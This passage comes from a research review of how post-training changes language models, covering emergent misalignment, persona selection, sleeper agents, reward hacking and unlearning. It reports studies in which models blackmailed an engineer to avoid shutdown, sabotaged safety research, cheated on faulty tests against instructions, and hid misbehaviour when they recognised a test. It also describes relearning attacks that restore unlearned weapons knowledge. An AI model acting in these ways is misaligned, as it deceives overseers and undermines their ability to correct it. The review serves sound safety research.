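However, the toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the study on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion weights. In each model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their levels after DPO, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Just over half of the neurons moved the stream away from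 toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, with a net reduction in toxicity.

The layer that training adds can therefore be thin in two ways. In the counting models it was concentrated in a few neurons, often in the later part of the network, while in the toxicity experiments it was small at every point but spread throughout the network. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the drift penalty causes the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make larger, more local changes. If the French assistant's makers had used DPO, a search for a single "no French" switch could fail even though the training had changed very little.

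### The pull back towards pretraining

A thin layer should be easy to disturb. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes elasticity as a general reason why it is. Elasticity includes "resistance", a tendency to keep the pretrained distribution, and "rebound", a quick return to it when later training opposes the earlier post-training.

Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model that compresses several datasets has to compromise between them, and the largest has the most influence. Suppose the pretraining data is k times the size of the alignment data, and a small third dataset disturbs the model. The theorem implies that the model's fit to the alignment data then worsens about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor.

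Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiffer one, which corresponds to pretraining, stretches less. The analogy can mislead because a model's weights do not move back by themselves, and the effect appears only when someone trains the model further.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned models and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier copy gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the difference varied greatly. In one case the loss was 0.2268 for imitating the earlier copy and 0.3229 for imitating the later one, while in another the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated copy's writing is, so a lower loss does not by itself show that the model is being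 drawn back.

To test rebound, the researchers trained models to produce positive film reviews or safe replies, then trained them on a smaller set of opposite examples. Models given more of the first training performed better at the start of the second but worse by the end. Performance dropped quickly and then levelled off. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A spring analogy can explain a faster return, but it is less obvious why models with more of the first training should finish below the others.

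The theorem also describes one model fitted to all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another, and later data can have more influence than their size suggests. It assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation. They also say that cost prevented them from testing elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment. Their experiments support the claim that post-training is fragile more strongly than the claim that the amount of data explains this fragility.

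### When a shared feature fades

An unwanted skill should be harder for training to remove if it shares components with a wanted one, but *Hidden not Deleted* found that sharing can also make it easier to remove, in a network small enough to trace completely.

The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same line, as in the simplest form of superposition. Deleting that line would damage A as well as B. The researchers instead trained the network to stop reporting B while keeping the compression step fixed. They measured detection of B as the chance that the B output is higher for a random input with B than for a random input without it. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

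After training, the score was 0.505. When the researchers restored one number, the constant added to the B output, the score rose to 0.815. Training had left a useful signal in place but pushed it below the threshold at which the output becomes active. Recovery was only partial, since the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a detection threshold that gave about 1% false alarms.

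Because the researchers held the compression step fixed, the internal representation was certain to survive, and this experiment could not have detected its deletion. When they let that step change too, B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the constant no longer helped. They then trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B itself, and B's contribution still shrank to 0.0025. B's contribution did not shrink when they kept B out of the inputs.

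B weakens because it interferes with the features that share its dimensions. While the network has to output B, training preserves it despite this interference. Once B's output no longer matters, training on the other outputs reduces the interference by weakening B. Some information about B remained even then, since a nonlinear probe scored about 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression, but adding a small amount of noise reduced the score to chance.

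This suggests that a large model could lose an unused ability during further training on other things, even if the original training only hid it. How quickly the ability fades would depend on whether it interferes with the model's other work or supports it. An assistant that still needs to read French might keep the features it uses for reading but lose those used only for writing. But the researchers state that their study does not establish that language models behave the same way. Their network is tiny, and its features are independent numbers with known meanings, unlike the related concepts in a language model.

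### Later training can hide good behaviour

If training tends to cover old behaviour instead of deleting it, the same should be true of good behaviour. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, found signs of this in reasoning models. They studied versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on long worked solutions. The training made the models strong at mathematics, but two of them responded harmfully to 29% to 45% of requests in two safety benchmarks, notably more than ordinary aligned models do.

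Adding reminders or examples of safe behaviour to the prompt reduced these rates to between 1% and 34%, but also lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from about 90% to between 75% and 87%. The researchers therefore suspected that strong reasoning activity was masking an older tendency to refuse. When they removed neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safe replies, harmful responses became clearly less common. Removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference.

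These results have other possible explanations. A model that follows instructions could obey a safety reminder without having any hidden safety mechanism. Removing reasoning neurons might make a model worse at writing a harmful answer, which would also lower the rate. The researchers also used material from one of the two benchmarks to choose which neurons to keep, though safety improved on the other as well.

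The results of their repair method reduce some of these doubts. They trained a small add-on to make the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the model with its reasoning neurons removed. The full model became much safer and kept its reasoning ability, although the training included no examples of safe replies. The method also worked on a medical model. This fits the idea that the models already had what they needed to behave safely, but the add-on may also have taught them something new.

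So a company can suppress a safeguard without meaning to. If the makers of the French assistant later train it heavily on programming, it might start answering in French again, even though none of the new data trained it to. The same result is also somewhat encouraging, because restoring a suppressed safeguard may take much less work than rebuilding it.

### What small changes and fast reversals prove

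A very small change to the weights is not enough to prove that training added only a thin layer, and neither is the reversal of the behaviour after a little more training. Researchers often infer a thin layer from these two observations.

Small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in output. Suppose a component multiplies 4,096 numbers, each either 1 or −1, by 4,096 weights and adds the results. Changing every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total increases it by about 4.1, which is more than the original gap of 3 logits in the refusal example. Weights can also change a fair amount and still score high on common measures of similarity. If two weight vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, the difference between them is 14% of that length. Lee and colleagues also measured the size of the differences directly and found them tiny, which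 is better evidence than cosine similarity.

Training can also change few of a model's weights without being confined to a thin layer. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined ten models and seven training algorithms, including DPO, and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights changed noticeably. But the changes were spread over nearly all of the weight matrices, and within each matrix they could affect almost every direction the matrix can represent. If training only added a wrapper in the last few layers, one would expect the changes to be concentrated there.

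How much of the old network is preserved also depends on the training settings. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each with different step sizes, and compared them once they fitted the new data equally well. Models trained with larger steps did worse on six tests of general ability, and the main directions in their residual streams had rotated further from those of the base model. Doubling the step size roughly doubled this rotation but less than doubled the improvement in loss, so larger steps caused more internal change for the same progress. Every model lost some general ability, so "unchanged network" is too strong even for fine-tuning with small steps.

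In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified network and found four regimes. Fine-tuning reuses fixed features in some regimes and learns new ones in others, with or without building on what pretraining provided. The regime depends partly on the scale of the initial weights and how that scale differs between layers. A thin layer is therefore one possible result of fine-tuning, and developers can make it more or less likely.

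Fast reversal can be explained simply, without any pull towards pretraining. In the refusal example, training takes about 1,107 units to move the gap from 3 to −7. Training in the opposite direction returns the gap to 3 in about 30 units, because it begins at almost full strength when the model's responses are nearly always wrong by the new target. The calculation shows that a strong preference between two available options is easy to reverse, and it would be the same if the model had started out refusing and then learned to answer.

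The model's output after the reversal is more informative than the reversal's speed. If the French assistant went from English to fluent, accurate French after a few examples, those examples could not have taught it the vocabulary and grammar. A quick switch to only a few stock French phrases would be weak evidence that it had retained its French. Its makers would also need a control, as in other relearning tests, including those for particular forgotten knowledge.

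*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tests this view more directly. It isolates the part of alignment that changes only the final choice of tokens, then compares a model that has just this part with a fully aligned one. The more closely the two match on a task, the stronger the case for a thin layer on that task, although matching outputs cannot establish what happens inside the network.

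*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes accounts in which safety training changes outputs more than representations as "research hypotheses rather than settled explanations". That is a fair judgement of the general claim. The evidence is good for particular small models and behaviours, but there is much less evidence for the largest assistants, which go through far more reinforcement learning than any model described here. Some researchers also think post-training works by selecting a character that the model had already learned to imitate. If so, a small change to the weights could have wide effects on behaviour.

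## The view that training selects and reshapes a character

A base model can continue a novel, a political speech or a quarrel on a web forum, each in a suitable voice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic base a theory of post-training on this ability. To predict what a person will write next, a network needs some model of what that person knows and wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science fiction. Post-training then draws out one character, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. The researchers say the idea is not original to them.

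On this view, as on the thin-layer view, post-training mostly reuses what pretraining supplied. But a change of character should affect behaviour even in situations unrelated to the training examples, whereas a thin layer would change only the behaviour those examples cover.

Some evidence from inside the network suggests that post-training reuses features from pretraining. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on the finished assistant too. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in activation space that tracks how Assistant-like a character is. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotional content in base models as accurately as in post-trained ones. This evidence may overstate the reuse, because features from pretraining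 may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates.

### What a reply implies about its author

To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. A strict version of the theory treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

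Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as a careful programmer with probability 98%, a careless one with 1.9% and a malicious one with 0.1%. Suppose also that these characters would slip an unexplained security hole into 1%, 20% and 80% of their programs. Training on insecure programs then shifts the probabilities quickly:

| Insecure programs seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
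| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 23% | 77% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

A malicious programmer would presumably also give malicious advice about money or medicine, so the theory predicts that misbehaviour will spread well beyond code. But this prediction depends on the invented numbers. If careless programmers left holes just as often as malicious ones, the careless character would end up with 95% of the probability, and the model would merely become sloppy. Researchers can easily choose numbers to fit a result they have already seen, so correct predictions made in advance would be better evidence for the theory.

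The formula also suggests why unwanted characters remain available. Training examples can make a character very improbable, but they can't bring its probability to zero unless the character would never have produced them. The prompt counts as evidence too. If training has left the malicious character with a probability of one in a thousand, a prompt that is a thousand times more likely to occur in a story about such a character than in other stories raises that probability to about 50%.

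The wording of the training replies could matter for the French assistant. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to say it doesn't know instructions it has been given will make it more willing to lie in general. They recommend training it to say that it can't reveal them. By the same reasoning, the company should train the assistant to reply that it can only answer in English, rather than "I don't speak French".

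Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, so a description of the character was enough to change which language the model used.

### Emergent misalignment

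The theory's best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security holes that the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

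The original study had two controls. One used secure code, and the other used the same insecure answers but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control is more informative because the model practised writing exactly the same code, but the code implied something different about its author.

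Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training data on subjects far from code also caused it. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad answers. This result is harder to explain as imitation, because the model receives only a numerical reward, whereas the example answers in supervised fine-tuning might contain traces of a malicious style for it to copy. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

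Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on GPT-4o's activations. They picked the thousand entries whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the model with each. The entry with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

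Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open models. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the network.

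*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues used the same bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, from a few narrow problems, and became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Losing safety training therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may contribute in other models.

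Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence against the thin-layer view, at least the version in which training attaches a local wrapper. If training had only attached a wrapper that adds security holes to programs, the model would not also recommend bank robbery. But the change to the weights can still be tiny. Turner and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, studied the effect using changes as small as a rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix. Such an adapter adds the product of one column of numbers and one row to the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means adjusting about 8,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

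The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour without removing its source.

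### Training on reasons

Good examples might improve a model's character in general, just as bad ones can make it worse. Anthropic had a practical reason to test this, because in fictional scenarios Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe their attempts to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They measured misbehaviour as an average over three kinds of scenario, in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

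The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses under extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses contained much more explicit discussion of the assistant's reasons. With the best instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

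Another dataset resembled the test far less. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The dataset's 3 million tokens worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test. Without the rewriting step, the rate rose to 19%.

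| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasons | about 3% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, full version | about 1% |

It is hard to see how a wrapper could account for the last row, because the advice data contained only conversations, whereas the tests gave Claude tools and let it act on its own. It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. The extra instructions and the rewriting also changed the answers in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their methods work. Dataset size doesn't explain the result, since a comparison of some of the datasets at 8,000 conversations each came out similarly.

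Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. But older characters remained in the models they started with. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

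### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant is an important part of how current models behave, but they don't know how much of that behaviour it leaves unexplained. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from an internet meme, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

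A middle possibility is a simple mechanism that selects between characters. In one example, a model has two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice that lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model misleads the user although neither character lies. The French assistant could likewise be switching to a character who speaks only English. A probe for deception might then find nothing, even though the French-speaking character would still be available.

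Some results count against both extremes. Outside the usual chat format, Claude mostly continues text like a base model, with no sign of a hidden agenda. But in one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant Claude would get a probability problem, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model showed no such preference across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected the user's message, so post-training did more than select a speaker.

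It is also unclear whether the theory will hold as reinforcement learning grows. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so they had no characters to draw on. Enough reinforcement learning might therefore give a language model goals that belong to none of its characters, or gradually distort the Assistant until it resembles nobody in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues note that post-training grew substantially during 2025 without making the theory a noticeably worse guide, but this is their impression and they did not measure it. They consider it plausible both that the theory will remain useful and that it won't.

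### Misbehaviour that survives correction

If unwanted characters remain available, corrective training might stop them appearing in most situations but not all. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early demonstration that bad behaviour can outlast safety training. The usual objection is that the researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose. Their result shows that such behaviour can persist, but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it.

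Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad data with good, which is closer to how bad data could enter training by accident. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

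They also mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. One of Betley's reassuring controls had a similar problem. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, though GPT-4o hardly did so.

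The Bayesian account can explain this pattern. Training favours a character who is malicious around code and helpful elsewhere, because that character fits both the insecure code and the helpful conversations. A character who is always malicious or always helpful fits only one of them well.

Correcting a model afterwards worked better than diluting the bad data. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and 0.41% of its answers with the Python prompt were misaligned. They collected 800 answers from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers. This is weak evidence that the misalignment persisted, compared with the results from mixed data.

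The most realistic case is a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They let a model learn to cheat in programming environments like those Anthropic uses to train Claude. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, reports that the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Asking the model to cheat during training prevented these other behaviours, presumably because following an instruction doesn't suggest malice.

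The objection to *Sleeper Agents* is much weaker for this model, because nobody had trained it to sabotage research. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made the model behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted over many steps. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in the safety training of Claude 4, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

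Studies differ on how far learning to cheat leads to other bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment on their main test. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) did find wider misalignment in a simple public environment, averaging over four or five training runs for each condition. It also tested whether training on documents beforehand would prevent the spread. The models seemed to have accepted the documents' claims, but cheating still made them more misaligned. This limits what one can conclude from *Teaching Claude Why*, which doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat.

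### Cheating in company

A model's context can change its behaviour a great deal without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to suit the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

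Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show the agent a method that works. There is evidence for both. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was identical. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat without it.

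The effect depended largely on what was in the agent's context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

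Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. But cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes a group of 100 Gemini agents working on mathematical conjectures. One discovered a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. Against instructions, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported it.

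These experiments show that a model's rate of cheating in one setting can be a very poor guide to its rate in another, even with the same weights. They don't show that training had suppressed a habit of cheating, because GPT-5.6 Luna may always have cheated rarely when alone and often with others.

### Lost or dormant

Suppose two models give no misaligned answers in a test. The first has lost the disposition and would behave well anywhere. In the second it is dormant, appearing only in response to a certain cue. The rate that a test measures is

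measured rate = sum over situations of (share of the test) × (rate in that situation)

If the cue never appears in the test, both models score zero, however many questions the testers ask. If it appears in one prompt out of 10,000 and the second model then misbehaves 25% of the time, that model's average rate of misbehaviour is 0.0025%. About 97.5% of 1,000-prompt tests would find no misbehaviour. A larger test helps only if it includes the cue, and the developer may not know what the cue is.

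A low rate can also result from training on the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios modelled on the blackmail test. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour also returned when researchers made it less likely to recognise a test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since documented four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

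A model's activations can change before its measured rate of misaligned answers does. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad health advice or insecure code into good training data, the feature for morally questionable characters became noticeably more active once 5% of the data was bad. At that level, the model still scored zero for misalignment, the same as a model trained only on good data. Misaligned answers appeared only when around 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and around 75% for code.

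## Does knowledge remain after a model is trained to forget it?

Most of the training described so far aimed to change what a model does. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model, such as someone's private details or facts useful for making a biological weapon. This makes it a harder test of the thin-layer view, because knowledge that survives training that targets it directly would very probably survive training that only discourages its use.

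### What unlearning methods optimise

Developers start with a "forget set" of texts that contain the unwanted knowledge and a "retain set" on which the model should perform as before. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the training objectives by whether they act on the text a model writes, its output probabilities or its activations.

The simplest approach reverses ordinary training and raises the loss on the forget set. By itself this soon ruins the model, so developers usually minimise

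−(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

where α sets how strongly training protects everything else.

Other methods train the model to prefer a different answer, such as "I don't know" or a plausible falsehood. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO. For each text in the forget set it minimises

−(2/β) log σ( −β log [π(text) / π₀(text)] )

As in DPO, the updates shrink as training succeeds.

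A third approach scrambles internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction u and trains the model to move its activations h on forget-set text towards c·u, where c is a fixed number, by minimising ‖h − c·u‖². It also trains the model to keep its activations on the retain set close to what they were.

Some unlearning methods filter the input or edit activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that these methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying representation intact.

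A model can satisfy any of these objectives by changing its output probabilities or its activations at one layer, while the knowledge stays in its weights.

### Counting what comes back

The relearning test is the usual way to find out, and an invented example shows how to read it. A model answers 80% of the questions on some subject correctly. After unlearning it answers 30%, and after some further training 70%. Unlearning took away 50 points and retraining restored 40 of them:

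(70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 80%

But the retraining may also have taught the model some of this knowledge. Suppose a model that never had the knowledge improves from 30% to 45% after the same retraining. Those 15 points are new learning, so only 70 − 45 = 25 points count as knowledge that the first model had retained. That is 50% of what unlearning seemed to remove, rather than 80%.

Comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten material matters most when the retraining uses that material. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that leaks almost nothing under ordinary questioning. On one test it scored 0.01 for leakage, while seven other methods scored between 0.6 and 1.8. Retraining the model on the forgotten material still weakened the forgetting. This shows that the unlearning is easy to undo, but a model that had never seen the material would also have learned some of it from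 the retraining.

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used invented biographies as the forget set, so they could train a comparison model without them. After brief retraining on the biographies, the unlearned models recovered far more of the answers than the comparison model learned in the same time, which shows that they had kept some of the information. For facts from pretraining, such a comparison model is usually far too expensive to train.

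### Bringing back facts that nobody retaught

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided the need for the comparison model by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that could not be inferred from them.

They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In the language of information theory, the weights after unlearning and the correct answer should share no information:

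I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0

The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out a founding date of a million years ago, but choosing between 1948 and 1949 requires knowing the date.

Their test works as follows:

1. The researchers collect facts that reveal very little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century.
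2. They train the model to forget all of them.
3. They retrain it on four-fifths of the facts.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining did not include.

If the model now gets these right, the information must have come from its weights. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, and each round tested 157 questions. The facts included historical dates, material from school and university subjects, and items from a filtered version of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

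Deeb and Roger tried three methods: raising the loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They first looked at versions whose accuracy on other material had fallen by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, at least 88% of the earlier accuracy returned with every method.

This percentage is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It doesn't correct for guessing. If the original scored 80%, a ratio of 88% means the unlearned model scored about 70%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model had about 83% of the original's advantage over chance. This correction is small and doesn't change the conclusion that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

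Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one set of runs with RMU, the researchers increased its strength until accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge. A model can therefore perform badly even on other material and still hold the facts it was trained to forget. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related point that a model whose general ability has collapsed should not count as robustly unlearned, however badly it does on the forgotten material.

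Two further experiments checked whether the test works. In the first, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them, so they knew the birthdays were still in the model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% after the hiding step, and the test's retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. In the second, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, not far above chance. The test can therefore find hidden knowledge while adding little new knowledge.

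The birthdays were an exception when the researchers added them by fine-tuning. After two of the three ordinary unlearning methods, less than 35% of the accuracy returned, about what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had added the birthdays only superficially, as in the wrapper experiments, and that this made them easier to remove. Many unlearning studies use invented facts of this kind, so a method that succeeds in them may still fail on knowledge from pretraining.

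The test can also miss knowledge that remains. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test does not apply to skills such as programming, because they can't be divided into independent parts, and retraining a model on four-fifths of a skill would also teach it the rest.

### Why one fact revives another

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, think that retraining on one date can bring back a different one because unlearning damages machinery that many facts share. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by forgetting what a capital is or that a name should follow "is". By their measure, unlearning this sentence weakened "The capital of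 Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the sentence about France. Retraining on other facts then repairs the shared machinery, and the model can recall the original fact again.

They tested this idea on 50 unlearning runs. In each, they noted when the loss on other text had risen by 0.1%, kept unlearning past that point, and then retrained the model. Retraining reversed only the forgetting that happened after that point. Deeb and Roger had tolerated far more damage than this, which would explain why so much knowledge came back in their experiments.

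Stopping older methods at the same 0.1% limit does not solve the problem, because by then they had lowered accuracy on the facts meant to be forgotten by at most one percentage point. Sondej and Yang instead changed how each update is calculated. Their method, CIR, removes patterns common to many texts from the activations and gradients before it adjusts any weights, so the resulting update is mostly specific to the fact.

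Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe the problem geometrically. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations. Older methods mainly change the activations along those directions, and retraining reverses these changes first. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

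1 − e^(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a constant and the variance is that of the activations along the direction in question. If the exponent is −3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore take the dominant directions out of the objective, so that unlearning acts on the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU).

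They used Deeb and Roger's design on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP cyber-security questions and, for comparison, on a test of general knowledge. "MLP breaking" is an objective from Sondej and Yang that disrupts the output of the feed-forward blocks.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
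| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
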